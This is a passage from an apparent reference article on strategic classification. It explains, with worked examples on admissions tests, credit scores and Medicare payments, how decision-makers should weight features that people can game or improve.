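In this example, the mistakes help applicants with tutors and hurt those without. Hu and colleagues prove that this pattern holds much more widely. Besides the unequal costs described earlier, their model assumes that costs are linear and that the true standard is no stricter for the disadvantaged group than for the advantaged one. The college knows all this but has to publish one rule for everyone.

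They show that one rule classifies the advantaged group perfectly and another classifies the disadvantaged group perfectly. They then set aside any rule that another rule beats regardless of how the college weighs the two kinds of error. The only mistakes the remaining rules make are accepting unqualified members of the advantaged group, who can manipulate their features easily, and rejecting qualified members of the disadvantaged group, who can't. A rule based on grades alone breaks this pattern in the tutoring example by accepting some untutored applicants with poor test scores, but the college could do better by setting a suitable minimum test score for each level of grades.

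Hu and colleagues also ask where a college would set its threshold if it used a single score. They assume that the groups are the same size, that scores are evenly spread, that both kinds of error are equally bad, and that one group's costs are a fixed multiple of the other's. If every point costs the same, every threshold between the two groups' perfect thresholds produces the same number of errors. If points cost more at higher scores, the college chooses the strictest of these thresholds, because the two groups differ least there in how many points they can gain. If points cost less at higher scores, it chooses the most lenient.

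The college could try to reduce the difference by paying part of the disadvantaged group's costs. Hu and colleagues give an example in which this subsidy makes some people in both groups worse off and nobody better off. Scores run from 0 to 1, and the true standards are 0.4 for the advantaged group and 0.3 for the disadvantaged group. Without a subsidy, the college's best threshold is about 0.398, which classifies the disadvantaged group perfectly but wrongly admits advantaged applicants with natural scores from 0.272 to 0.4.

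In this example, a subsidy benefits only the college, which does best by paying 44% of the disadvantaged group's costs and raising the threshold to about 0.546. It then classifies the advantaged group perfectly but rejects qualified disadvantaged applicants with natural scores from 0.3 to 0.348. Disadvantaged applicants who still get in pay more than before. Under the example's cost formula, an applicant with a natural score of 0.35 pays about 0.99 for a place worth 1, even after the subsidy, up from about 0.47. Advantaged applicants face the higher threshold without a subsidy.

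The subsidy causes harm by giving the college a reason to raise its threshold. Hu and colleagues therefore suggest that a college offering help should keep classifying people as it did before. This again requires commitment, since the college could make fewer mistakes by breaking its promise. They also show that in some cases the college and both groups would prefer that nobody could change the feature. In those cases, the college can benefit everyone by making the feature fixed, for example by accepting only scores from tests taken before the announcement.

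### When applicants can trade one feature for another

Under the separable costs of Hardt and colleagues, by contrast, the best weights depend only on costs. In the linear case, presenting features y instead of x costs max(0, α·(y − x)), where α lists the cost of a one-point increase in each feature, and α·(y − x) is the sum of each feature's change multiplied by its cost per point.

Suppose a grade point costs 0.4 and a test point costs 0.1. An applicant with 80 for grades and 60 on the test has a total of 140. Presenting 76 for grades instead saves 1.6, which is enough to add 16 test points. The applicant now has 76 on each, for a total of 152, at no net cost. With enough such trades, anyone could pass a rule that weights the two features equally.

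If a place is worth 1, an applicant with record x is willing to move to any record y for which α·y is at most α·x + 1. Let s be the lowest value of α·y among the records that the rule accepts. The applicant then gets in exactly when α·x is at least s − 1. This is true of any rule, however complicated, so the college can only choose a cut-off on α·x. The simplest way is to publish a linear rule with weights proportional to α, which here means counting a grade point four times as much as a test point.

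The weights are proportional to the prices even if the prices are unrelated to graduation. An applicant with 80 for grades and 60 on the test and one with 70 for grades and 100 on the test both have α·x = 38. Their natural totals are 140 and 170, so only the second will graduate, but every rule accepts both or rejects both.

The easily altered feature deserves less weight here only because of the free trades. Suppose the cost of a grade point rises towards infinity while a test point still costs 0.1. The college would then have to judge applicants almost entirely on grades, because an applicant could offset the cost of any test score by giving up a tiny fraction of a grade point. If grades were fixed, however, nobody could make that trade, and the college could keep equal weights, raise the threshold to 160 and make no mistakes.

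A separable cost function cannot represent a fixed feature. Sundaram and colleagues objected that, with this kind of function, at least one of any two students with different records could switch to the other's record, including the grades, at zero cost. Hu and colleagues use the same linear formula but only allow features to increase, so a student cannot offset the cost of a higher test score by lowering their grades.

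Hardt and colleagues extend their method to cases where a person can choose the lowest of several separable costs. The college then needs a cut-off for each cost and accepts only people who meet every cut-off. Their algorithm's running time can grow exponentially with the number of costs. For arbitrary distances between records, even finding a near-optimal rule is NP-hard, so no known method is fast in every case. The threshold shift avoids this difficulty because it starts with a good rule for natural features and only has to preserve its accuracy.

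### When the college misjudges the costs

The threshold shift is only as accurate as the college's estimate of G. Suppose the college thinks a test point costs 0.1 and raises its threshold from 150 to 160. If a point actually costs 0.08, applicants can gain 12.5 points, and the college accepts everyone above 147.5. If a point costs 0.125, they can gain only 8, and the college rejects qualified applicants between 150 and 152.

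The second mistake shows why it isn't safe to assume that manipulation is very easy. Rosenfeld and Rosenfeld emphasize that a strategy-robust rule depends on qualified people responding to it. If the college expects them to gain more points than they can, it will reject them.

They work out the damage when the features of qualified and unqualified people follow bell curves of the same shape. Let m be the distance from each group's average to the ideal threshold and e the error in the estimate of G, both in standard deviations. Let Φ(z) be the share of a normal distribution that lies below z. The extra share of people misclassified is

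Φ(m) − ½[Φ(m − e) + Φ(m + e)].

If m is 2, the rule misclassifies 2.3% of people when the college knows the costs. An error of one standard deviation raises this to 8%, and an error of two raises it to 25%. The weights are the same in each case, so all the extra mistakes come from a misplaced threshold.

Errors in estimating costs matter most for features that are easy to change. With linear costs and a weight of 1, applicants can gain 1/c points on a feature that costs c per point. If the college thinks a point costs 0.02 when it costs 0.01, it expects a gain of 50 points, but the actual gain is 100. The same 0.01 error on a feature that costs 0.5 changes the expected gain by only about 0.04 points. For a fixed feature, the college doesn't need to know the exact cost, as long as it knows that the cost is too high for anyone to change the feature. In Rosenfeld and Rosenfeld's calculations,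 small errors also accumulate across many features, until the rule does little better than chance.

Their most pessimistic theorem shows that for any two different sets of relative costs, there is a population for which some rule is perfect under each set, but every rule that is perfect under the assumed costs misclassifies half the people under the true ones. Real populations are unlikely to be this extreme. In experiments, Hardt and colleagues found that their rule still worked well when they gave it somewhat inaccurate costs. The theorem rules out a guarantee that covers every population, but it doesn't show that a small mistake in the costs usually ruins a rule.

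Rosenfeld and Rosenfeld propose that a college choose a range of plausible costs and look for the rule with the best worst-case performance over that range. Their method adds a penalty proportional to G, the most points anyone can gain. With quadratic costs, G is proportional to √Σ(w_k²/c_k), so weight on a feature that is easy to change adds a lot to the penalty, while weight on a fixed feature adds nothing. They introduce the penalty mainly to make the problem easier to solve, but it also discourages the college from relying on easily changed features. If the college is unsure whether applicants can gain 1 point or 3, halving the weight on the test halves that uncertainty, so the college may have a reason to change its weights even if all applicants face the same costs.

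The rule itself can also change the costs of manipulation. Alhanouti, Bayraksan and Naghizadeh (2026), in *Robust Strategic Classification under Decision-Dependent Cost Uncertainty*, give the example of colleges that made tests optional during the COVID-19 pandemic. Demand for test preparation fell and so did its price, while families spent more on essay coaching and extracurricular activities. In their model, a college chooses this year's weights knowing that they will affect next year's costs, though not exactly how. It minimizes this year's errors plus the errors it would make next year under the worst costs its choice could produce. The best rule for this year alone may therefore be a poor choice, because its weights could lower the costs of manipulation for later applicants.

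Alhanouti and colleagues make the problem solvable by replacing G with an upper bound based on the largest weight and the feature that is easiest to change. This bound is loose when some features are fixed. If grades have the largest weight and the test is the easiest feature to change, the bound is computed as if grades were as easy to change as the test, so the method may guard against manipulation that can't happen.

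### How many past records the college needs

A college that learns its rule from past records also needs to know how many records are enough. That number depends on the *Vapnik-Chervonenkis (VC) dimension* of the available rules, which is the largest number of people for whom the rules can produce every possible pattern of acceptances and rejections. When the rules can produce more patterns, one of them is more likely to fit the records by luck, so the number of records needed grows roughly in proportion to the VC dimension. Linear rules with d features have a VC dimension of d + 1.

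Sundaram and colleagues calculate the same quantity after people respond, and call it the strategic VC dimension. If everyone faces the same cost for the same change, it is d + 1 minus the number of independent directions in which changes are free. With grades and a test, it is 3 if no changes are free, the same as without manipulation. If changes to the test are free, it falls to 2. Any rule that gives the test some weight would then accept everyone, so only rules based on grades alone are still useful.

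The theorem assumes finite costs, but the threshold shift gives the same answer when some features are fixed. When everyone can gain the same number of points, manipulation only lowers each linear rule's effective threshold. This doesn't add any possible outcomes, so the college needs no more records than it would without manipulation.

The result changes if each person can have a different cost of changing features. Sundaram and colleagues prove that the strategic VC dimension can then be infinite with only two features, even if everyone wants to be accepted. Their proof takes any number of people with identical natural features and assigns each possible subset of them a point on a circle. Each person is willing to move only to the points for subsets that include them. A straight line can separate any one of these points from the rest, and a rule that accepts only people beyond that line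 accepts exactly the members of that subset. The rules can therefore produce every pattern of acceptances, so no number of records is enough to guarantee a good choice of rule.

This construction needs a different, unusual cost for every person. The tutoring example has only two costs, so the number of patterns is at most the number possible among tutored applicants multiplied by the number possible among untutored ones. That product grows slowly enough that learning is still possible, although the college can't avoid the errors that come from using one rule for both groups.

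Linear rules can also remain learnable when many people have different costs, as long as a simple formula connects the costs to their features. In an example from Filmus and colleagues, a person's second feature measures their resources. Someone with a value of 3 can move up to 3 units in any direction, and someone with a negative value can't move at all. A college can still learn a linear rule here, and it needs only a little more than twice as many records to halve the error rate. Their theorem also covers fixed features, because an equation and two inequalities are enough to state that grades stay the same while the test score changes by at most r.

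## How much weight to leave on a feature that some people can game

The college in the earlier examples either admits an applicant or doesn't, but many decisions come in degrees. A lender sets an interest rate, a search engine orders its results, and a college chooses the size of a scholarship. When each extra point brings a slightly better outcome, people have no threshold to reach, so they raise each feature until raising it further isn't worthwhile. Mistakes also vary in size. Economists usually measure them by the mean squared error, which is the gap between what a person receives and what they should have received, squared and averaged over everyone.

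If gaming were equally hard for everyone, the decision-maker could again leave the weights unchanged, because everyone's score would rise by the same amount and the decision-maker could subtract it. This correction fails when some people can game more easily than others.

### One feature and unequal gaming ability

Frankel and Kartik (2021), in *Improving Information from Manipulable Data*, study a decision-maker who sees a single feature. Suppose a college awards scholarships on a test score x. It wants each award y to match the student's natural score η, and it uses the linear rule y = b₀ + bx. Students differ in gaming ability, γ. A student's best response is to add bγ points, so the college sees

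x = η + bγ.

Students who submit the same score may therefore have different natural scores, and the larger b is, the more tutoring accounts for the differences between submitted scores. If b is zero, nobody prepares and the submitted scores match the natural ones exactly, but the college does not use them.

Suppose η and γ are uncorrelated and each has a variance of 1, and the college sets b₀ so that awards are right on average. The mean squared error is then (1 − b)² + b⁴. The first term is the error from responding too little to real differences between students. The second term comes from gaming. A student adds bγ points, each worth b, so gaming changes the award by b²γ.

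| How the college chooses the weight | Weight | Mean squared error |
|---|---|---|
| Ignores the test | 0 | 1 |
| Fits the rule to old records | 1 | 1 |
| Refits until the weight stops changing | 0.68 | 0.32 |
| Commits to the best weight | 0.59 | 0.29 |

The weights come from Frankel and Kartik, and the errors follow from their formula. In this example, a college that relies on its old records does no better than one that gives everyone the same award. A weight of 0.68 is an equilibrium because refitting the rule to the scores that result from it produces 0.68 again.

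The college can still improve on the equilibrium weight of 0.68 by using the test less. At that weight it makes the best possible use of the scores it receives, so a small change does almost no harm. But a lower weight also reduces gaming, which makes the scores more informative. Lowering the weight by 0.01 cuts squared error by 0.0064 because the scores are more informative, and adds only 0.0004 because the college no longer makes full use of them. The added error from each further reduction grows as the weight falls, and at 0.59 the two effects balance.

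Frankel and Kartik prove that the best committed weight is always positive and below any positive equilibrium weight. They restrict the college to linear rules but allow natural values and gaming ability to be correlated in either direction. When the two are uncorrelated, the size of the reduction depends on a single number, k, which is larger when the feature is easier to manipulate, when gaming ability varies more or when natural values vary less. The equilibrium weight solves k²b³ + b = 1, and the committed weight solves 2k²b³ + b = 1. Both approach 1 as k approaches 0, and both approach 0 as k grows. The committed weight stays above 79% of the equilibrium weight for every k, so a college that has already adjusted to gaming should reduce the weight only a little further.

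Frankel and Kartik also find a version of the result when everyone has the same gaming ability but the feature has a maximum. Information is then lost because people with different natural values end up at the maximum.

### The temptation to use the data fully

Suppose the college announces a weight of 0.59 and students respond. Gaming now distorts the scores less than it would in equilibrium, and a regression on them gives a weight of 0.74. If the college switches to 0.74 after the tests are in, its error falls from 0.29 to 0.26. The next class expects 0.74 and prepares for it, and the error rises to 0.37, which is worse than if the college had never promised anything.

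The *commitment problem* is that the announced weight is right only because of how people respond to it, but once they have responded, a different weight would be more accurate on the college's own data. An analyst who refits the model each year and adopts the better fit will undo the policy without realizing it.

Competition makes commitment harder. If hundreds of colleges use the same test, none of them has much influence over how hard students prepare. A college that gives scores less weight than the data support makes worse decisions than its rivals, while students go on preparing for the others. Frankel and Kartik therefore read the equilibrium as a prediction of what will happen in a competitive market, and the committed weight as something a regulator could impose or colleges could agree on. They suggest that the more competitive the sector, the less accurate admissions will be. A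 dominant search engine is better able to commit, because websites optimize specifically for its rules.

### Ball's model of several features

With only one feature, the college can't rely less on what people can change and more on what they can't. *Scoring Strategic Agents* (Ball, 2025) extends the analysis to any number of features. Its main example is a credit score. A borrower can spread spending over several cards to use a smaller share of each card's limit, but this doesn't make them less likely to default.

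For each feature j, a person has a natural value η_j and a gaming ability δ_j, and chooses a distortion d_j. The lender sees

x_j = η_j + d_j.

The person wants the highest possible decision y, and distorting feature j costs d_j²/(2δ_j). Under a linear rule with weight b_j on that feature, the same marginal comparison as before gives the best response:

d_j = b_jδ_j.

When gaming ability is zero, the feature is fixed. As in the earlier case where every point had a constant value, fixing grades has no direct effect on test preparation, but it matters because it changes the weights the college should choose.

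The lender wants y to match the person's quality θ, which nobody observes at the time. Natural values are imperfect signs of quality, so the rule would make some errors even if nobody manipulated anything.

Ball solves this model under three degrees of commitment.

In the first, which he calls *signaling*, the lender sees every feature and then uses them in whatever way is most accurate. There is exactly one linear equilibrium, and in it the lender learns everything that natural values reveal about quality only if manipulation moves everyone's score by the same amount. If gaming ability varies independently on every feature, the lender always loses some information, and loses more as the stakes rise.

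In the second, *scoring*, an intermediary such as a credit-scoring company sees the features, commits to a formula and passes on only the total. The lender can use the total as it likes, so it will take the score at face value only if the score is right on average, meaning that borrowers with a score of 0.6 have an average quality of 0.6. If the intermediary cut every weight by a fifth, the lender would rescale the scores to undo this. But the intermediary can cut some weights and raise others, and the lender can't reverse that without knowing which features produced the score.

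In the third, *screening*, the lender itself commits to a rule, as the college with a weight of 0.59 did.

Hiding the features therefore partly substitutes for a promise. It improves accuracy except in the special case where manipulation makes every feature less informative by the same factor. It achieves nothing when there is only one feature, because the lender can work out that feature from the score. It would also achieve nothing if the lender could obtain the full credit file and compute its own weights.

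Decisions become less sensitive to manipulation at each step from signaling to scoring to screening. Ball measures this sensitivity by the variation in scores that gaming causes, so the weights don't all have to fall at every step, and some can rise between signaling and scoring.

### Which features get too little weight

To compare features one at a time, Ball assumes that each natural value equals quality plus an error, that the errors are uncorrelated across features, and that gaming abilities are too. Quality has a variance of 1. Let σ_ε be the standard deviation of a feature's error, σ_δ the standard deviation of gaming ability on it, b its weight and s the sum of all the weights. For every feature, the weights satisfy:

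- Signaling: 1 − s = σ_ε²b + σ_δ²b³
- Scoring: λ − s = σ_ε²b + 2σ_δ²b³, where λ is a number above 1
- Screening: 1 − s = σ_ε²b + 2σ_δ²b³

The left side is the benefit of slightly more weight, which makes the score follow quality more closely. The right side is the harm from the added noise, which comes partly from the feature's own error and partly from gaming. A lender without commitment takes the amount of gaming as given. A lender or intermediary with commitment also accounts for the extra gaming that a higher weight would provoke, which doubles the last term. The constant λ raises the weights under scoring to keep the score right on average.

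All the weights are positive in all three cases. A feature gets more weight than another if it has less error or less variation in gaming ability, and no more of the other. Every weight is lower under screening than under scoring.

Ball then asks how each weight compares with the weight that would be most accurate after people have responded. A feature is underweighted if it gets less than that and overweighted if it gets more. Unless scoring and signaling coincide, the best score underweights at least one feature and overweights at least one other. Under screening, at least one feature is underweighted, and the rest may or may not be. In both cases the order of the features depends on

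τ = σ_ε³/σ_δ.

The rule underweights a feature more when its τ is lower. Variation in gaming ability lowers τ, as one would expect. More surprisingly, the cube means that an accurate feature's weight should be set further below its best after-the-fact value than an inaccurate feature's weight.

Suppose a test has σ_ε = 1 and σ_δ = 1, and an essay has σ_ε = 2 and σ_δ = 4. Gaming ability varies four times as much on the essay, but τ is 1 for the test and 2 for the essay, so the rule underweights the test more. Solving the screening equations gives the test about 7% less weight than would be best afterwards, while the essay gets almost exactly its best weight. The essay is so noisy that it receives little weight anyway, so few people bother to game it. A more accurate feature gets more weight, which gives people more reason to game it.

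This qualifies a remark by Frankel and Kartik, who expected that a credit score should rely relatively more on the length of a borrower's history and less on current card balances if the history is harder to manipulate. That is correct if the two features are equally accurate. Otherwise, a lender has to know both how accurate each feature is and how easily people can change it.

### Grades and a test

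The following example applies Ball's model to the college with two features. The numbers were calculated for this reference and don't appear in his paper.

Suppose quality has a variance of 1. Grades and the natural test score each equal quality plus an independent error with a variance of 1, so they are equally informative. Applicants can alter their test score but not their grades, and their ability to game the test has a variance of 4. Ball's theorem on individual features assumes that gaming ability varies at least a little on every feature, so fixed grades are a limiting case in which τ for grades is infinite.

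Let b₁ be the weight on grades and b₂ the weight on the test. The college adjusts the intercept to remove the average effect of gaming. Its mean squared error is

(b₁ + b₂ − 1)² + b₁² + b₂² + 4b₂⁴.

The first term is the error from responding too little or too much to quality, the next two come from errors in the features, and the last comes from differences in gaming.

| Rule | Weight on grades | Weight on test | Mean squared error |
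|---|---|---|---|
| Best weights if nobody manipulates | 0.333 | 0.333 | 0.333 |
| The same weights once people respond | 0.333 | 0.333 | 0.383 |
| Equilibrium without commitment | 0.362 | 0.277 | 0.362 |
| Score that hides the features | 0.386 | 0.254 | 0.360 |
| Committed rule | 0.375 | 0.25 | 0.359 |
| Test dropped | 0.5 | 0 | 0.5 |

The committed college cuts the weight on the test by a quarter and raises the weight on grades by an eighth. Grades gain weight only because they have to replace some of the information that the college no longer takes from the test.

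The lower weight also shrinks the advantage of good tutoring. Under the original weights, an applicant whose gaming ability is one standard deviation above average scores 0.22 higher than one with the same natural record and average gaming ability. The gap falls to 0.15 in equilibrium and 0.125 under the committed rule.

After people respond to the committed rule, gaming adds only 0.25 to the variance of the test score, and the most accurate weights for the resulting data are 0.357 on grades and 0.286 on the test. A college that switched to these weights after the scores came in would reduce its error from 0.359 to 0.357. If applicants expected the switch, they would prepare more and the error would be 0.363, slightly higher than in equilibrium. A college that kept refitting would end up at the equilibrium weights. Refitting converges quickly here, but it doesn't always, as the simulations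 in a later section show.

Most of the improvement in this example comes from taking manipulation into account at all. Moving from the original weights to the equilibrium reduces the error by 0.021, and commitment reduces it by only another 0.002. Commitment mattered more in the example with one feature, where it cut the error from 0.32 to 0.29. Here the college can also use grades, so it already relies less on the test. A college with good fixed features has less to gain from a promise that it may find hard to keep.

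### How far the results depend on the assumptions

Ball assumes that gaming ability is unrelated to quality and to natural values. This is doubtful in admissions, since families who can pay for tutoring often send their children to better schools. If gaming ability is a sign of quality, the case for a lower weight weakens and can become a case for a higher one, as explained in the next section.

The ranking by τ also requires uncorrelated errors. Grades and test scores may err in the same direction, for instance if a quiet place to study raises both. With correlated errors, the best weight on a feature can be negative even if the feature rises with quality, because the college uses it to cancel the error in another feature. Ball gives an example in which greater variation in gaming ability makes the signaling equilibrium very slightly more accurate. This can't happen when an intermediary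 sets the best score.

The most restrictive assumption is that rules are linear. In slides from 2020, Frankel and Kartik acknowledge that nonlinear rules would typically do better. Ball constructs an extreme example with one feature. The lender gives a good rate to borrowers who present one exact value, a worse rate to those who present another, and a terrible rate to everyone else. Borrowers choose between the two values according to how hard each is to reach, so their choice reveals something about where they started. When gaming ability varies enough, this rule beats every linear rule, including those that require the lender to commit. Ball doesn't recommend it, which requires borrowers to control the feature perfectly, the lender to measure it without error, and everyone to take part even if they fare badly.

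More practical nonlinear rules may exist for yes-or-no decisions. In *Score-based mechanisms*, Perez-Richet and Skreta (2024) study approval when people can falsify a score at a cost. The decision-maker can assign any probability of approval to each score. In several leading cases, the best rule still makes some people bear the cost of falsification, because their willingness to bear it helps to sort them.

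A linear rule also gives everyone a reason to manipulate, whereas a threshold gives a reason only to people near it. The earlier threshold example with tutored and untutored applicants called for less weight on the test too, but a college shouldn't assume that the weight should fall by the same amount in both models.

Finally, everyone in these models knows the weights. Some organizations keep their formulas secret, hoping to reduce manipulation. Ball points out that this could work if it lowered everyone's return from gaming equally. But if people form different beliefs about the formula, they will distort their features by different amounts, and these differences add noise just as unequal gaming ability does.

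### Whether to drop the test

Institutions often remove a feature they distrust. In the example with grades and a test, dropping the test gives an error of 0.5, by far the worst result. Dropping it would beat the original, unadjusted weights only if the variance of gaming ability exceeded 13.5, more than three times the assumed value. At 13.5, both rules have an error of 0.5, while a committed college would keep a weight of 0.197 on the test and have an error of 0.382. Even at a variance of 100, it would keep a weight of 0.117 and have an error of 0.422.

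Some weight is always worthwhile here because people game the test less when it has less weight. A very small weight gives them almost no reason to prepare, so the test score is nearly as informative as if nobody could change it. Halving the weight divides the variance that gaming adds to the final score by sixteen. The same reasoning applies when the decision maker cannot commit to a weight in advance. For any variance of gaming ability, the equilibrium error in this example is (1 − b₂)/2, which is below 0.5 whenever the test has positive weight.

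Dessein, Frankel and Kartik (2025), in *The Test-Optional Puzzle*, reach a similar conclusion without relying on a linear rule. They identify broad conditions under which a college that requires test scores does at least as well as one that makes them optional. The result can hold even if some students have higher preparation costs than others, but the college must be able to commit to how it will use the scores. It can then promise to disregard them where they would mislead it, so seeing them can't make it worse off. An argument for dropping an alterable feature therefore has to show that something stops the institution from choosing the right weight and keeping to it, or that the institution has some aim other than accuracy.

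Many institutions can't set each weight separately. *Strategic Feature Selection* (Kaur, Patil and colleagues, 2026) studies Medicare Advantage, a programme in which the US government pays private insurers more for patients with more recorded illnesses. Insurers respond by recording more diagnoses. The agency in charge has removed some conditions from the payment formula, including angina and a form of malnutrition, because insurers could too easily over-report them. It estimates the remaining weights with a standard regression.

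Kaur and colleagues suppose that the agency can choose only which features to include and how strongly to shrink all the weights together, using ridge regression. They find that removing features because they are easy to manipulate is generally a mistake. A feature that insurers can easily inflate may still be worth keeping if it predicts costs well and the other features are about as easy to inflate, since the same amount of shrinkage then suits them all. Removal becomes attractive when a few features are much easier to manipulate than the rest, because shrinking every weight enough to control those few would waste the information in the others. Removing a feature is also attractive when another that is harder to manipulate carries nearly the same information.

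In this model, removing a feature helps only because shrinkage doesn't let the agency choose every weight freely. If it could, a larger set of features would never do worse than a smaller one.

They tested this on 5,000 simulated patients with 30 recorded conditions. A rule that kept 25 of the conditions and shrank their weights had an error about 40% lower than one that kept all 30 and shrank theirs. It also did better than a rule that removed every condition health-policy researchers had identified as most inflated. The 25 conditions included all six groups of these inflated diagnoses found in the data. The simulated insurers responded exactly as the model assumes, so the test supports the method's logic more than it predicts what real insurers would do.

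Kaur and colleagues shrink weights for a different reason than Ball. In their Medicare model, every insurer has the same manipulation costs, so manipulation raises all payments by the same amount, and the agency could undo this by lowering the intercept. They assume, however, that the agency keeps the intercept from the old data. Even if the agency could adjust the intercept, it would need to know the costs to do so correctly. They give an example with a single feature whose true weight is 1 and whose ease of manipulation is between 0.5 and 2.5. If the agency keeps the weight and subtracts its best guess of the inflation, the excess error can reach 1. If it halves the weight and subtracts nothing, the excess error is at most 0.64.

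They then add a second feature that has a correlation of 0.98 with the first and is known to be hard to manipulate. Keeping both features and shrinking their weights limits the excess error to about 0.24, and keeping only the second limits it to about 0.17. A college might similarly drop a coachable test if an older, uncoached test measured almost the same thing.

Dropping a feature also spares applicants the cost of gaming it, which the mean squared error leaves out. Suppose average gaming ability in the college example is 5. The average applicant then spends 0.19 on test preparation in equilibrium and 0.16 under the committed rule, measured in the same units as the score. If the college adds these costs one for one to its error, the total is 0.55 in equilibrium and 0.5 with no test, so a college that can't keep a promise about weights would do better without the test.

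A college that can keep a promise about its weights would do better still with a weight of about 0.12 on the test and 0.44 on grades, which lowers the combined total of its mistakes and applicants' costs to 0.44. Caring about applicants' costs isn't enough to make a college choose these weights, because once applicants have paid for their preparation, the college can't give the money back, and the most accurate use of the scores is the same as before. These totals are again this reference's own calculations, and they depend on how much the college cares about applicants' costs compared with its own mistakes.

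A college's refusal to collect scores may also be more believable than a promise to give them little weight. Applicants can check whether a college asks for a score, but they can't see how an admissions officer uses it. Dessein and colleagues discuss this in their earlier paper, *Test-Optional Admissions* (2023), as one possible reason for test-optional policies. A related reason is that a college may be unable to stop its officers from giving the test too much weight.

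Their preferred explanation is that a college may want to admit some students, such as talented fencers, whom the public would reject for their low scores. If the fencers don't submit scores, the public can judge them only by the average for the group, and it may accept them all. The public understands that students who withhold scores tend to have low ones, so the policy works without fooling anyone. The students in this model can't change their scores, so the model doesn't support the idea that colleges should drop tests because people can prepare for them.

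Some applicants can't take the test. Dessein and colleagues exclude this case from their general result, because a college that requires a score gets no applications from people who can't get one. Garg, Li and Monachou (2020) analyse the trade-off between the information a feature provides and the people it shuts out. They conclude that whether a college should drop a test depends on both how much the rest of the application reveals and how access to the test differs between groups. If grades, essays and references are already informative, dropping the test loses little information, and a wider pool of applicants may be worth more. If they reveal little, dropping the test may hurt the applicants the college hoped to help.

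Dropping a feature also affects how people try to change the remaining ones, including those that take years to change. Lee and Suen (2023), in *Gaming a Selective Admissions System*, model a university that considers both an applicant's high school and a later admission test. In the model, when the university abolishes the test, families put more effort into getting their children into selective high schools, and the university admits a worse selection of students.

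## When an alterable feature deserves more weight

The case for putting less weight on an alterable feature rests on the assumptions that changing the feature doesn't affect a person's quality and that people who can change it easily are no better, on average, than people who can't. If either assumption is false, the feature may deserve more weight than it would get from old records.

### When studying raises both the score and the ability

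In the earlier example, the college wants applicants with a total of at least 150, and each applicant can add up to 10 test points. When the added points had no effect on graduation, the college had to announce a threshold of 160. Suppose instead that applicants gain points by learning the material, so that an added point counts as much towards graduation as a natural one. The college can now announce a threshold of 150. It admits everyone who started at 140 or above, and all of them graduate.

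If only half of each added point is real, the right threshold is 155. The weakest applicant admitted starts at 145, adds ten points and ends with a real total of 150. In general, if a share s of each added point is real, the college can set the threshold as low as 160 − 10s without making mistakes. A threshold of 160 would be just as accurate, because applicants who can't reach it don't study and so don't qualify, but fewer people would graduate.

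The same reasoning applies to weights. In the scholarship example with one feature, natural scores and gaming ability each had a variance of 1 and were uncorrelated. If b is the weight on the test and a share s of the gain is real, the mean squared error becomes (1 − b)² + b²(b − s)².

| Share of the gain that is real | Best weight | Mean squared error |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0.59 | 0.29 |
| Half | 0.78 | 0.10 |
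| All | 1 | 0 |

A college that also values the learning itself should go further. At a weight of 1 in the last row, a small increase does almost no harm to accuracy but makes everyone study more. If students have an average gaming ability of 1 and the college values a point of learning half as much as it dislikes a unit of squared error, its best weight is about 1.11. That is more than the weight of 1 it would have chosen from old records. (These figures are this reference's own calculations.)

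*Linear Strategic Classification with Endogenous Improvements* studies yes-or-no decisions when outcomes are uncertain. Each person's chance of a good outcome depends on their features, and this relation stays the same after people change their features. With one feature, the most accurate threshold lies between the one set by ignoring people's responses and the one set by treating every response as manipulation.

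When it is difficult to estimate how much people will improve, it helps that the paper proves the best rule for pure manipulation is never less accurate than the best rule for people who don't respond. Suppose an applicant with a total of 150 has an even chance of graduating. If the college announces a threshold of 150, applicants who start just below it climb to 150, and the college is wrong about half of them. If it announces 160, those applicants stay where they are and are rejected. Their chance of graduating is below one half, so the college is wrong about fewer of them. Applicants who start between 150 and 160 now study to reach 160, which makes them more likely to graduate. The stricter rule is more accurate partly because the first group doesn't improve, so a college that wants more graduates may still prefer the lower threshold.

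The paper also tests trained classifiers on real records with simulated responses. On home-equity credit data, the error was 38.9% for a classifier trained without accounting for responses, 32.5% for one trained to account only for manipulation and 22% for one trained to account for improvement. The theorem compares ideal classifiers, and trained ones don't always follow it. On law-school data, the classifier trained to account only for manipulation had an error of 30.1%, compared with 5.3% for the one trained without accounting for responses.

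These tests generate people's new outcomes from the relation between features and outcomes in the old data, so they assume that every feature that predicts success also causes it. On that assumption, the parents who buy books and leave them unread would be helping their children at school. A decision-maker usually needs to separate the features that cause success from those that only predict it.

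### Improvable and manipulable features

Chen and colleagues sort features into three kinds. *Immutable* features can't be changed, changing *improvable* features alters the true outcome, and *manipulable* features can be changed without altering it. A manipulable feature may still help predict the outcome. They treat a feature as manipulable if nobody knows what changing it does.

Suppose an applicant is g points short of a linear rule's threshold. When the costs of changing different features don't interact, the total cost is √(Σc_jd_j²), where d_j is the change in feature j. The applicant's best response divides effort among features as it would under the quadratic costs described earlier. Let Ω be the sum of w_j²/c_j over the features the applicant is willing to change. Closing the gap then costs g/√Ω, and because acceptance is worth 2, the widest gap worth closing is 2√Ω. Chen and colleagues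 calculate Ω separately for improvable features (Ω_I) and manipulable ones (Ω_M).

Suppose a rule gives a weight of 1 to both an improvable feature with c = 1 and a manipulable feature with c = 0.2. A person can close a gap of 2 by improving alone, 4.47 by manipulating alone, and 4.90 by doing both. When a person does both, five-sixths of the points come from manipulation. If the weight on the manipulable feature falls to 0.2, five-sixths of the points come from improvement instead.

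The classifier that Chen and colleagues recommend minimizes a sum of two error rates. The first is the share of people it would misclassify if people responded only by manipulating. The second, multiplied by λ, is the share it would still reject if people responded only by improving. A person whose score is g below the threshold can be accepted by manipulating if g is at most 2√Ω_M, and by improving if g is at most 2√Ω_I. Minimizing the sum therefore tends to keep Ω_M small and Ω_I large, which moves weight from manipulable features to improvable ones. A larger λ makes the classifier more lenient, and a very large λ makes it accept everyone.

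The obvious alternative is to drop the manipulable features. Chen and colleagues compared the two approaches on four datasets, with simulated responses:

| Data | Error after manipulation, features dropped | Error after manipulation, recommended rule | Accepted after improving, features dropped | Accepted after improving, recommended rule |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Card payments | 29.7% | 29.4% | 40.8% | 55.5% |
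| Adult incomes | 33.6% | 29.0% | 61.7% | 52.1% |
| German loans | 36.1% | 34.2% | 34.0% | 53.0% |
| Spam | 10.2% | 14.7% | 16.9% | 39.8% |

The last two columns give the share of people with a bad outcome whom the rule would accept if they changed only improvable features. The recommended rule had the lower error on three datasets, though the difference on card payments was negligible. Dropping the features was clearly better for spam. Nobody observed whether the people who "improved" would have had better outcomes.

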